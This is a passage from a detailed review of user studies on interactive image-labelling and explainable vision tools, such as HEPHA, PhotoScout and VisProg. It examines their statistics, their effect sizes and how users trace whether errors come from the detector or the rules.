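Zhou and colleagues write that HEPHA "significantly outperformed" the neural network in accuracy and time, but they report no statistical test of either. Chance is unlikely to explain a 41-point gap between averages. The nine-point gap is less certain, because its reliability depends on how much the results varied from person to person. HEPHA beat the version without editing on all four collections, which would happen about one time in 16 if the two were equally good.

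The reported statistical tests concern workload, which participants rated after each task on five scales from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Zhou and colleagues compared the ratings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly go in the same direction. The test gives a *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tools were equal.

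| Rating | HEPHA and the version without editing | HEPHA and ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | *p* = 0.7248 | *p* = 0.1880 |
| Hurry | *p* = 0.4697 | *p* = 0.7496 |
| Frustration | *p* = 0.7559 | *p* = 0.2216 |
| Effort | *p* = 0.0422, lower with HEPHA | *p* = 0.2078 |
| Own performance | *p* = 0.0613, higher with HEPHA | *p* = 0.0009, higher with HEPHA |

Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05, so the lower effort with rule editing just qualifies. But the table has ten tests, and if the tools were really equal, ten independent tests would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the example of four tests, which lower the threshold to 0.0125. Ten tests lower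 it to 0.005, and only one result in the table passes: people thought, correctly given how inaccurate ResNet was, that they had performed better with HEPHA than with ResNet.

Zhou and colleagues say that a lack of interpretability often frustrated users, but participants didn't rate ResNet as significantly more frustrating than HEPHA. This doesn't prove that the two were equally frustrating, since a study of 16 people can easily miss a real difference.

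How easily it can miss one is a question of statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. UCLA's *power analysis for paired sample t test*, a guide for researchers, explains the calculation for studies that measure each person twice. It depends on the effect size *d*:

*d* = average difference between the two measurements / standard deviation of the differences

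The standard deviation measures how much the difference varies from person to person. If people score 9 points higher on average with one tool than with another, and the standard deviation of that difference is 12 points, then *d* is 9/12, or 0.75.

For a power of 80% and the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 / *d*² + 2

Here 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 2 is a correction for small samples. For an effect size of 1, the formula gives 10 people, the same as the program that UCLA uses. With a standard deviation of 12 points, it gives:

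| Real difference in accuracy | Effect size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 0.75 | 16 |
| 6 points | 0.5 | 34 |
| 3 points | 0.25 | 128 |

A study of 16 people therefore has a good chance of detecting only fairly large effects, of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. If showing boxes raised accuracy by 3 points, it would detect the improvement only about 16% of the time, even if the boxes were the only difference between the tools compared.

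The power of the HEPHA study was probably lower than this, because each person used each tool on a different collection, which adds variation to the differences. Comparisons within one collection have even less power, because they compare four people using one tool with four others using another. The difference would have to be about 2.4 standard deviations for 80% power. UCLA also warns that if the data are skewed, a small sample may have less power than the calculation suggests.

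The same problem affects Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that rule editing adds no burden, which they base on finding no significant differences in mental demand, hurry or frustration. *Sample Size Justification* notes that non-significant results are especially hard to interpret when a study could detect few of the effects of interest. An equivalence test can check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter, but it usually needs far more people. In the chapter's example, ruling out an effect of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power takes 136 people in each of two separate groups.

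### What participants said about the boxes

The participants' comments provide some evidence about the display. Zhou and colleagues say that the detected objects and masks "help users review visual information and formulate their labeling logic". They cite P5, who described what to do when unsure how to edit a rule: "I check which objects are included in the images". P5 would then change the rule and expect the accuracy to rise.

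This is a plausible use of the boxes. A person looking at a picture of a conference room might not think of a microphone until they see a box with that name, and they also learn from it that they can use "microphone" in a rule. But P5 doesn't mention boxes or masks, and people can see which objects are in a photograph of a kitchen without them. P5 also describes looking for ideas rather than finding out why a particular picture has the wrong label, and expects better accuracy without saying whether the edits worked.

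The evidence from ResNet is a complaint by P6, who had used it on the glaucoma pictures: "I have no idea how to proceed". P6 blamed the lack of explanation of how the tool labelled the images. The complaint is good evidence that some people want an explanation, but it doesn't show which kind would have helped, because P6 had no rule, boxes or editor and was working with a model that was often wrong. P6's favourite feature of HEPHA was the menu that ranks objects for use in a rule.

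Zhou and colleagues also asked participants to rate HEPHA's features on a seven-point scale. They report strong approval of several:

- 11 of the 16 strongly agreed with the statement about the visual display of the rules.
- 10 strongly agreed that the coloured blocks made rules easy to edit.
- All 16 agreed that seeing the accuracy for each label helped them refine rules, 10 of them strongly.
- 11 agreed that the suggested pictures helped to improve the rules.
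- 10 agreed that the suggested objects were useful.

The reported ratings include none for the boxes or masks, and the reported reasons for preferring HEPHA don't mention them either. The two common themes among the 14 people who found HEPHA the most helpful were rule editing, which nine mentioned, and the recommendations, which seven mentioned.

Even a high rating for the boxes would have been weak evidence that people used them. *Req-Space* (2026), a study of a tool for reviewing requirements with interactive visualisations, compared ratings with records of what 20 participants did. Seventeen rated a list of requirements with related wording positively, but only 13 opened the list and only five selected or compared anything in it. Records of use are also imperfect, because people can find information helpful without clicking on it. But in HEPHA, people had to open a picture to see its boxes,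 and Zhou and colleagues recorded the shared screens. Those recordings could show how often participants opened pictures with wrong labels and what they did next.

### Two attempts at debugging

P13 gave the clearest account of finding and fixing errors, and it didn't involve boxes. P13 noticed that "the rule with high accuracy might be overgeneralized". To check, P13 searched the gallery for all the pictures with the rule's label, saw that many were mislabelled, corrected the labels and generated the rules again. Accuracy usually improved a lot.

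HEPHA's panel shows accuracy for each label on the pictures set aside for that label. If only those pictures count, a bad rule can still have high accuracy. For example, a rule that called every picture a conference room would score 100% for conference rooms, because it would get all ten of them right, but it would mislabel every kitchen and bedroom. P13 found such mistakes by looking at the labels alone, which is much easier with kitchens than with eyes or warblers.

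P1 wanted to know "why a particular image cannot be labeled by the rule", so as to identify the missing predicates, but the boxes didn't explain this. Suppose a photograph of a conference room shows a table, a cabinet, a person and six folding chairs, and the detector finds them all. The conference room rule rejects the picture, but each clause fails for a different reason. The table clause fails because of the cabinet, the microphone clause fails because there is no microphone, and the clause that requires more than eight chairs fails because there are only six. HEPHA displays all these facts, but the user has to work out from them why the rule rejected the image. In response to P1's remark, Zhou and colleagues propose an explanation feature for future versions.

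The study recorded accuracy, time, the number of labels and participants' opinions, but didn't measure how often people succeeded at this kind of reasoning. It doesn't report how many wrong labels participants noticed, or how often they correctly worked out the cause. A participant could also have reached high accuracy by trial and error. P13 checked the accuracy panel in every cycle, and P7 tested possible edits by previewing the labels they would produce.

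### Would experts get the same results?

HEPHA is meant for specialists, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't recruit any for the study, which they list as a limitation. An ornithologist would know more useful features to put in a rule than a student who has just read a tutorial, so editing rules might help experts more. The boxes might help experts less, because they may already know what to look for, or more, because they can more easily notice when a mask has missed the edge of the optic disc.

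The participants were also unusually comfortable with logic. Zhou and colleagues say that 11 of the 16 had some background in coding, and in the initial survey ten reported at least three years of programming experience. Programmers are used to combining conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and to checking which of them has failed. A doctor or ecologist who has never done so might find it harder to connect the boxes with the rule. Two of the feature requests were for more complicated logic, such as one "or" nested inside another, which may reflect the participants' programming background.

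Zhou and colleagues also describe their bird and glaucoma tasks as simple compared with labelling microscope images of tissue, for example. There, the vision model would need to recognise many types of cell and gland, and FOIL might have difficulty combining them into a good rule. The boxes would also be more crowded. Within this study, the display was probably more useful in some tasks than others. For example, a box around a warbler doesn't show whether the model classifies its breast as yellow.

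No replication of the study appears to have been published. Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025) cite HEPHA in *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, a review of 90 systems in which people and software share the work of analysing data. They classified the systems' designs but didn't test any of the systems with users.

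## How do people fare when the model gives no explanation?

Without explanations, people can still correct a model's labels, add examples, check its outputs one by one, or guess what causes its mistakes. P6, a participant in the HEPHA study, felt lost working this way. A participant in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), which studied an augmented-reality tool with live heatmaps, found conventional detectors hard to improve "because you don't know what the system is looking at". But several studies have measured how well people do without explanations, and they sometimes do as well as people who get them.

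### Adding examples and guessing at causes

Novices have some mistaken ideas about which examples help. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020), non-experts taught an image classifier to tell three kinds of object apart. They mostly chose clear, typical examples and only sometimes included borderline ones. Some overestimated what the classifier could infer, and trained it on a container and its contents separately, although the two looked nothing alike. *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021) lists other common misconceptions that earlier research found, such as believing that consistent teaching means repeating the same example.

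People can also guess wrongly about why a model fails. In *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues (2020) asked eight people to teach a system called Pixie to detect a person riding a bicycle. Participants drew labelled boxes on pictures and wrote short descriptions, such as "person on top of bicycle". The researchers told them that the system would take everything into account, but its detectors learned only from the boxes. When Pixie did badly on new pictures, participant E6 thought the descriptions had become "a little muddled", but rewriting them would not have changed the detectors. E6 blamed the descriptions even though Pixie displayed its detections as boxes throughout.

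Checking outputs is safer because it doesn't require a theory of how the model works. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Twitter's algorithm for cropping pictures. Ordinary users discovered from the cropped pictures alone that it favoured white people over people of colour.

### Searching photo albums without reasons

*PhotoScout* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared a search tool that uses detected objects with one that gives no reasons. A PhotoScout user types a description, such as "Alice next to Bob holding flowers". A language model turns it into a logical query over detected objects, leaving gaps for terms the tool doesn't know. The user fills the gaps by tagging Alice's face in a picture, or by marking some pictures as right and others as wrong, and the tool looks for the simplest query that fits all the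 examples. Hovering over a picture shows boxes around the detected objects, and a sentence above the results explains the query in plain words.

The other tool used CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a picture matches a text or another picture. The tool returned every picture that scored above a cut-off. Users could reword the search or look for pictures similar to one they had found. With both tools, they could also add and remove pictures by hand.

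Each of the 25 participants did two searches with each tool, with five minutes per search. The albums held 420 pictures of a music festival and 352 of a wedding. Barnaby and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of returned pictures that are correct, with recall, the share of correct pictures that the search returns:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

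Suppose 40 pictures match the task, and a search returns 50, of which 30 match. Precision is 30/50 (0.6), recall is 30/40 (0.75), and F1, which would be 1 for a perfect search, is about 0.67.

Each cell in this table gives the average for PhotoScout, then the average for the CLIP tool:

| Search | F1 before manual correction | F1 after manual correction | Manual actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar and microphone | 0.82, 0.58 | 0.84, 0.63 | 10, 28 |
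| No people | 0.78, 0.29 | 0.77, 0.66 | 9, 21 |
| Bride left of groom | 0.77, 0.47 | 0.78, 0.66 | 9, 38 |
| Bride but not groom | 0.67, 0.43 | 0.68, 0.54 | 11, 22 |
| Overall, as reported | 0.76, 0.45 | 0.82, 0.61 | 10, 28 |

The manual actions are the pictures people added or removed by hand, plus the examples they marked in PhotoScout. The reported overall score of 0.82 looks too high, because the mean of the four averages above it is about 0.77. If 0.77 is correct, PhotoScout's advantage after correction was about 0.16 rather than 0.21.

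The CLIP users closed about half of the original gap by manually correcting the results. In the search for pictures without people, they more than doubled their score. But the work was tedious, and P14 said "it felt like I had to basically look through every image". The corrections also improved only the list of results and didn't change the model. People can go through 420 pictures this way in five minutes, but going through 40,000 would be impractical.

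When participant P9 typed "no people", CLIP returned many pictures with people in them. Many participants worked around this by finding one picture without people and searching for similar ones. This turned up close-ups of signs but missed other kinds of matching pictures, such as venues before the performances had started.

### The bride with her back to the camera

After manual correction, PhotoScout's advantage in the "bride left of groom" search was not statistically significant. Barnaby and colleagues trace this to the detector. Several people marked a picture of the couple dancing as a correct example, but the tool didn't recognise the bride because only the back of her head was visible. No query could then fit both the description and the example, so the search failed.

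A common reaction was to add more examples, which couldn't help while the dancing picture was still among them. Removing that picture would have helped. PhotoScout's users could inspect the detections in any picture, and some realised what was wrong. P5 lost confidence after learning that the tool had misclassified the bride's face. Eight of the 25 participants mentioned objects that the tool should have detected, and one suggested letting users correct the detector's labels. The CLIP users made more manual corrections in this search than in any other.

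PhotoScout's overall advantage is hard to attribute to its explanations, because its users also had a different underlying model, could tag faces, and could mark examples. Users had no comparable way to tell CLIP who the bride was, and P18 remarked that CLIP "doesn't seem to know its lefts and rights that well". A text explanation wouldn't have fixed either problem. Only two participants found PhotoScout's text explanations useful, and many never noticed them, even though the tutorial pointed them out. Barnaby and colleagues don't report how often people looked at the boxes, but they do report that several participants saw potential in a display of why a particular picture had or hadn't matched. P1 wanted much the same feature in HEPHA.

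### Correcting a text classifier's reasons

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known experiment on explanations and repair, which used text. Its program looked like an email client and sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. In explanatory debugging, the program shows the user each prediction and the reasons for it, and the user corrects both.

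The program used a naive Bayes classifier, which is simple enough to explain in full. It scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of the labelled messages by the probability of each word in the message, given that folder. The probability of a word is

P(word | folder) = (*p* + *F*) / (sum of *p* over all words + sum of *F* over all words)

where *F* is how often the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages and *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The extra occurrences prevent a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the folder's score to zero.

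Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 20 times in total in each folder. "Stanley" occurs four times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is 5/30 for hockey and 1/30 for baseball, so seeing it once multiplies the odds of hockey by five. The program displayed each word's probabilities as a pair of bars, and users could drag a bar upwards to increase *p*. If a user raised *p* for "Stanley" in the hockey folder from 1 to 6, its probability would become 10/35, and seeing the word once would multiply the odds of hockey by about 8.6. Users could also add and remove words. Other panels showed which words had affected a particular prediction and how much the size of each folder mattered.

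Of the 77 participants, none of whom had much programming experience, 40 used the version with explanations and word edits. The other 37 used a black-box version that gave no explanations and only let them label messages. Both groups started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible.

| | Black box | Explanations and word edits |
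|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Word edits | None | About 61 |
| F1 with a limited set of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People with explanations got better results from about 108 corrections than the black-box group got from 182, and improved the classifier about twice as much per correction. These results are for the classifier used during the session, which relied on a limited set of words. It automatically chose the ten most informative words for the black-box group and let the other group edit the list. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the black-box group's classifiers performed better, because that group had supplied almost four times as many labels. They never performed better when both groups had made the same number of corrections.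 Explanations and edits therefore saved effort, but people who kept labelling could end up with a more accurate model.

To measure understanding, Kulesza and colleagues gave participants three training messages about new topics and asked how the classifier would label twelve other messages, and why. They graded only the reasons. The two groups did about equally well when an obvious word decided the label, scoring 6.7 and 7.3 out of 8. When the deciding word had no natural connection with the topic, the black-box group, which had seen no explanations, scored 2.8 and the group with explanations scored 6.8. Part of that gap may be due to the test itself, because the group with explanations also got a chart of the important words to consult while answering, while the black-box group had to find the words in the messages. Few people in either group understood the effect of folder size, even though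 one version of the program explained it.

Several people in the black-box group asked for what the others had. C15 called the software "annoying" and thought it would have been easier to use "if we knew how it made predictions". C11 wanted a way to highlight key words. But workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the reasons from the effect of being able to edit them. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that explanations without editing would frustrate people, because they would see what was wrong but couldn't fix it, but the study didn't test this.

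### Why images are harder than email

The finding about obvious and subtle words probably carries over to images. People who have to guess will think of the natural clues first, so they may never suspect that a classifier recognises a woodpecker by the cactus in the picture. Having many labels probably helps with images too, but some image labels are harder to get. Anyone can label a message about hockey in seconds, whereas labelling an eye image for glaucoma takes a specialist. If labels are expensive, a method that needs a quarter as many is attractive even if its accuracy levels off lower.

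The email study's features were words, and both the user and the program can tell whether a message contains "Stanley". An image feature such as "contains a cabinet" depends on a detector that may be wrong. Nobody in the email study had to consider whether the program had misread a word, so its results can't show whether people would cope with reasons based on faulty detections. PhotoScout's bride search suggests that some people wouldn't.

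### A grid of sorted pictures

Sixt and colleagues tested whether explanations of an image classifier are better than a well-organised display of its outputs. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape related to the type of animal, then trained a neural network on the pictures. They measured what the network had learned by changing one property of a picture at a time. Changing the legs reversed its answer in 42% of cases, and changing the colour did so in 7%. Shape had a smaller but consistent effect, while background and posture had no consistent effect.

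Participants had to judge whether each of the five properties was relevant to the network. Each person saw one of three displays:

- **Sorted outputs:** a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy.
- **Counterfactuals:** rows of artificially altered pictures that showed what would have to change for the network to switch its answer.
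- **Concepts:** pictures with highlighted regions that matched patterns found automatically inside the network.

The researchers recruited 240 people and fixed their main hypotheses and tests in advance. After they excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 192 remained. The table shows how often these people judged each property correctly:

| Property | Sorted outputs | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
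|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All | 80.8% | 84.5% | About 32% |

The overall difference between sorted outputs and counterfactuals was not significant (*p* = 0.441). Counterfactuals made the colour bias much easier to find, but they changed the background very slightly, which some people took as a sign that the background mattered. People using the concept display scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

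The failure of the concept display matters for labelling tools because highlighted regions look a lot like masks. The regions had no names, and users often saw the whole animal highlighted and couldn't tell whether the network was responding to its colour, shape or legs. A mask named "table", next to a rule about tables, avoids that confusion, so the result is a warning about unnamed regions more than about detections.

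The grid was also more helpful than an ordinary gallery of results. Many people reasoned from its columns, comparing pictures the network classified with high and low confidence. A tool like HEPHA can't copy this directly, because its rules don't produce confidence scores. The nearest equivalent is P13's method of searching for every picture with the same label.

With sorted outputs, as with explanations, many people expected a relevant property to hold without exceptions. Participant P73 noticed that both animals could be blue and took this as evidence that colour didn't matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Someone looking through conference rooms and kitchens could make the same mistake, dismissing "table" because both contain tables, even though it is part of the rule.

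### More recent tests against no explanation

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, ran a larger test with 465 people. Participants studied pictures together with a network's labels, then predicted how it would label new pictures. One group got no explanations. Another saw uninformative heatmaps, and the rest saw highlighted regions from one of three methods: ACE, CRAFT, or the researchers' own VisionLogic, which checks by blurring a region whether an internal feature of the network depends on it. Averaging the three sessions gives these shares of correct predictions:

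| Display | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% | 89% | 86% |
| Uninformative heatmap | 63% | 89% | 80% |
| ACE | 69% | 86% | 80% |
| CRAFT | 61% | 89% | 78% |
| VisionLogic | 85% | 98% | 84% |

People did significantly better with VisionLogic's regions than with no explanation only for huskies and wolves (*p* = 0.03), the task meant to test whether they could detect a bias in the network. People without explanations also did worst on this task. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report significant gains over ACE and CRAFT but not over giving no explanation, and for foxes no method beat giving no explanation. This fits the email study, where explanations helped mainly when people wouldn't have guessed the real reason.

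The heatmap group was a control to test whether any explanation helps simply by making people pay more attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with the same kind of control, in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions with uninformative heatmaps than with no explanation.

In both experiments, people predicted labels and didn't repair anything. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) didn't test repair either, but it compares showing an intermediate output with giving no explanation while keeping the model the same. In the study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that read pictures of the cards. Some saw only the suggested move. Others also saw what the model had read, such as the total of their cards and the dealer's first card,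 but no boxes around the cards. With an accurate model, people who saw these readings chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

Furby and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.042 for the improvement, from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the readings help. A two-tailed test, which also checks for harm, would give about 0.08. Each group had only 13 people. The benefit was also inconsistent. Among people who saw the accurate model's readings and could correct them with sliders, those who used the sliders scored 83.8% and those who didn't scored 86.6%, about the same as people with no explanation. Only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them.

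## Can a user tell whether the detector or the rule caused an error?

A user who can see the picture, the boxes and the rule usually has enough information to tell whether the detector or the rule caused a wrong label. The HEPHA study didn't measure how often users get this right. Other researchers have tested parts of the task, mostly with systems that write captions, edit photographs or answer questions about pictures.

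### Four causes of one wrong label

Suppose again that a tool labels a kitchen "conference room". Its rule accepts a picture with a table and no cabinet, or with a person overlapping a microphone, or with more than 8 folding chairs. The label could be wrong for four reasons:

| Cause | What the boxes reveal | What only the rule reveals | Repair that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed object:** the detector overlooks a cabinet | A cabinet without a box | That cabinets matter | Box the cabinet, or lower the cut-off score for cabinets |
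| **False detection:** the detector takes a cook's whisk for a microphone | A box named "microphone" around a whisk | That microphones matter | Delete the box, or raise the cut-off score for microphones |
| **Wrong rule:** the kitchen has a table, and its cabinets are out of the frame | Correct boxes | A clause that accepts some kitchens | Edit the clause, or label more kitchens like this one |
| **Missing word:** an oven would give the kitchen away, but the detector never looks for ovens | An oven without a box | That no condition mentions ovens | Add "oven" to the detector's vocabulary, then to the rule |

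A user can find the cause most quickly by checking the picture against each condition in the rule clause that accepted it. If any condition is false, the detector made a mistake; otherwise, the rule is too loose. For "table and no cabinet", this takes two checks, however many boxes are on the screen. Without the rule, the user would have to check every box and every object without one.

When the tool wrongly rejects a picture, finding the cause takes longer because the user has to check every clause, and RAPID's warbler rules have nearly ten clauses per species. P1 in the HEPHA study wanted this kind of error explained.

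A word missing from the detector's vocabulary is the hardest cause of error to identify, because the user has to check the vocabulary to tell it from a missed object. Relabelling the picture won't help. If the detector reports only a table in both this kitchen and a real conference room, the two pictures have the same description, and no rule can separate them.

When the rule is at fault, comparing several mislabelled pictures may suggest a repair. In Zhou and colleagues' invented example, an ecologist notices pools in pictures that the tool wrongly labelled as boreal forest, and adds "no water pool" to the rule.

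Editing the rule can also make up for a weak detector. Suppose every kitchen has a cabinet and an oven, and the detector misses each of them 20% of the time. If the user changes the clause "no cabinet" to "no cabinet and no oven", a kitchen passes the clause only when the detector misses both, which happens 4% of the time if the misses are independent. Lowering the cut-off score for cabinets would also help, but the detector would then falsely detect cabinets in some conference rooms, and the clause would reject those pictures.

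### How detector errors combine

Even a perfect rule can fail often with a fairly good detector. Suppose a rule requires a table, a microphone and a projector, and the detector finds each of them 80% of the time when it is there. If the misses are independent, the probability of finding all three is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so the rule accepts only about 51% of the pictures it should accept. To accept 90% of them, the detector would have to find each object about 96.5% of the time.

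Misses are unlikely to be independent, because a dark or blurred photograph can make the detector miss several objects at once. If the detector always missed all three objects in the same pictures, the rule would accept 80%.

Missed detections are more likely to break rules that count objects. In a room with ten folding chairs, the detector has to find at least nine for "more than 8 folding chairs" to be true. If it finds each chair 80% of the time, it will find enough of them in only 38% of such rooms.

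With negative conditions, a missed object can make the rule accept a picture it should reject, because missing a cabinet makes "no cabinet" true. The next table shows what happens to kitchens that contain both a table and a cabinet, if the detector finds each of them 80% of the time:

| Detector finds | Share of kitchens | "Table and no cabinet" |
|---|---|---|
| Table and cabinet | 64% | False, as it should be |
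| Table only | 16% | True, so the label is wrong |
| Cabinet only | 16% | False, as it should be |
| Neither | 4% | False, as it should be |

The clause gives the correct result for 84% of the kitchens, although the detector finds both objects in only 64%. In another 16%, the detector misses the table, but the cabinet it finds is enough to make the clause false. In the remaining 4%, it misses both objects, and the result is correct only because it misses the table. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports the same relationship in an experiment that added errors to the concepts given to an exactly correct rule. Accuracy fell as the errors increased, but never below the share of pictures whose concepts were all correct.

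Other systems can reach correct answers despite visual errors too. For *Do You See Me* (2025), researchers read Claude Sonnet 3.5's reasoning on questions about pictures and found visual errors in 29.0% of the responses that ended in a correct answer. A user who opens only the pictures with wrong labels will miss such errors, which may cause wrong labels when the rule changes.

If the tool learns rules from examples, a missed object can also make it reject the correct rule. In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a user wants a crop of every person holding a baseball bat and provides three correct crops from one photograph. The detector has missed one of the bats, so the correct program produces only two crops. Because these don't match the user's three, the tool discards the program.

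In the paper's image search tasks, such as finding every cyclist with a helmet, the detector made at least one mistake in 59% of the pictures. Two earlier methods that treated the detector's output as correct found the right program in 73% and 55% of these tasks. The paper's tool, SmartLabel, found it in 99%, after an average of about six questions. SmartLabel allows for the detector's uncertainty and can ask the user about a particular detection as well as about the desired result. But the "users" were scripts that always answered correctly, so the experiment shows that correct answers about detections help, but not that people would give them.

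### Correcting one stage at a time

Researchers can find the weakest part of a system by having people do the work of one part and measuring how much the final result improves. Parikh and Zitnick introduced this approach, which they called human debugging, in *Human-Debugging of Machines* and applied it to a program that finds people in photographs. In one test, people replaced the component that recognises body parts. They saw only the information the component would have had, and labelled small patches of a picture as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg or foot. Recognising body parts was the program's weakest part, while replacing the component that judges how the body parts fit together made no consistent difference.

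Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, adapted the idea by asking people to correct a component's output instead of producing it from scratch. Their system wrote captions for photographs in three stages:

- A detector listed words for the objects and activities in the picture, from a vocabulary of 1,000.
- A language model wrote 500 possible captions from those words, without seeing the picture.
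- A reranker chose the caption that best matched the picture.

Crowd workers corrected the output of each component of an image-captioning system for 1,000 photographs. They added and removed words in the detector's output, marked captions from the language model that made no sense or were badly written, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each set of corrections back into the system, ran the remaining stages and had workers rate the new captions.

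| Stage corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker. This was understandable, because a caption that mentions an absent object looks like a detector error. In one example, the caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence. All three stages contributed to the error, but a user who saw only the caption would probably blame the detector.

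Errors in the later stages also cancelled some of the benefit of correcting the detector's output. Given a corrected list of activities, the language model could still produce captions like "A woman holding an office". The reranker was the last stage, so correcting its output improved the caption whenever its top ten contained a better one.

Correcting a detection sometimes made the caption worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". After workers corrected the list, the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. Correcting only the activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, from 57.8% to 57.1%.

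The same thing can happen with a labelling rule. If the detector misses both the table and the cabinet in a kitchen, the conference room rule, "table and no cabinet", correctly rejects the picture. If a user then adds only the missing table, the rule becomes true and the label becomes wrong. The user could easily conclude that the rule is bad, when the problem is that the cabinet's box is still missing. But with a readable rule, the user can work out why the label changed, which is much harder with a language model's estimate of what is likely.

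Removing false words from the captions helped much more than adding missing ones, partly because fewer than half of the objects on the detector's lists belonged there. Removals raised the share of satisfactory captions to 66.8%, while additions raised it to 58.5%. This pattern would favor showing users boxes, since a false box is probably easier to notice than a missing one. But detectors have changed a great deal since 2017, so the pattern may no longer hold, and a rule that includes "no cabinet" is especially sensitive to missed objects.

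Nushi and colleagues told the workers which stage to correct, so the experiment shows that people can correct detections but doesn't test whether they can tell when the detector is at fault. The system's designers did have to guess which stage was weakest, and they guessed wrong even though they knew the system well.

### The weakest stage varies

A labelling tool could offer users a small version of this test. The user would correct all the boxes in a mislabelled picture and reapply the rule. If the label were still wrong, the rule or the vocabulary would have to be at fault. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) describes an automatic version using CASTER, a system that answers questions by writing a small program and running it on detected objects. On 20,000 test questions, CASTER got 93.8% right with its own detections and 95.1% with the true list of objects. Detector errors therefore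 accounted for 1.3 percentage points of its errors, and faulty programs for the remaining 4.9.

*Vis2State* (2026) analysed a model's errors on four sets of visual puzzles. On three of them, the most common error was misreading the picture, which accounted for 44% to 55% of errors. On the fourth, the most common error was misunderstanding the puzzle or its rule, at about 44%.

Replacing the vision model can also change where errors come from. In an experiment in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), more than two-thirds of a system's errors came from misreading pictures when it used the older model LLaVA-1.5. When it used GPT-4o, all the remaining errors were in reasoning. A HEPHA user who has learned to blame the detector might therefore have to stop doing so after switching to a better detector.

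### Rewriting requests after seeing each step

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presents VisProg, a system in which users type a request, such as "Tag the 7 main characters on the TV show Big Bang Theory". The language model GPT-3 turns the request into a short program, in which each line calls a tool. For this request, one tool finds the faces, another retrieves the characters' names, and a third matches names to faces. VisProg displays the input and output of every line, including any boxes and masks, so a user can see whether it missed a face or retrieved the wrong names.

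Gupta and Kembhavi examined about 100 of these displays for each of four tasks and identified the step that caused each error. For general questions about pictures, the most common cause was a faulty program, which affected 16% of the questions. For tagging, the main cause was the step that retrieves names, and for photo editing, it was the step that selects the object. The displays therefore gave these two experts enough information to locate errors.

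They also tested whether the displays could help people repair errors. After someone had looked at the displays and reworded the requests, the results were better:

| Task | Original requests | Reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging: precision | 69.0% | 77.6% |
| Tagging: recall | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| Tagging: F1 | 63.7% | 75.7% |
| Photo editing: accuracy | 59.8% | 66.4% |

There were 107 editing requests, so the improvement in accuracy means that about seven more of them succeeded.

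Each change in wording addressed a particular step. Asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item" helped the detector find the right object, and asking for the "most recent CEO of IBM" instead of the "CEO of IBM" helped the system retrieve the right name. Without the display, users would struggle to guess which words had caused each problem.

But nobody reworded the requests without seeing the display, so the experiment can't show how much the display helped. People often rephrase a failed search without being shown why it failed, and some of those second attempts succeed. Each request was also reworded for a particular picture and scored on that same picture. The paper also doesn't identify who did the rewording. It refers to "a user" but describes no recruited participants, so the researchers probably did it themselves. They had built the system and knew which words each tool could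 handle.

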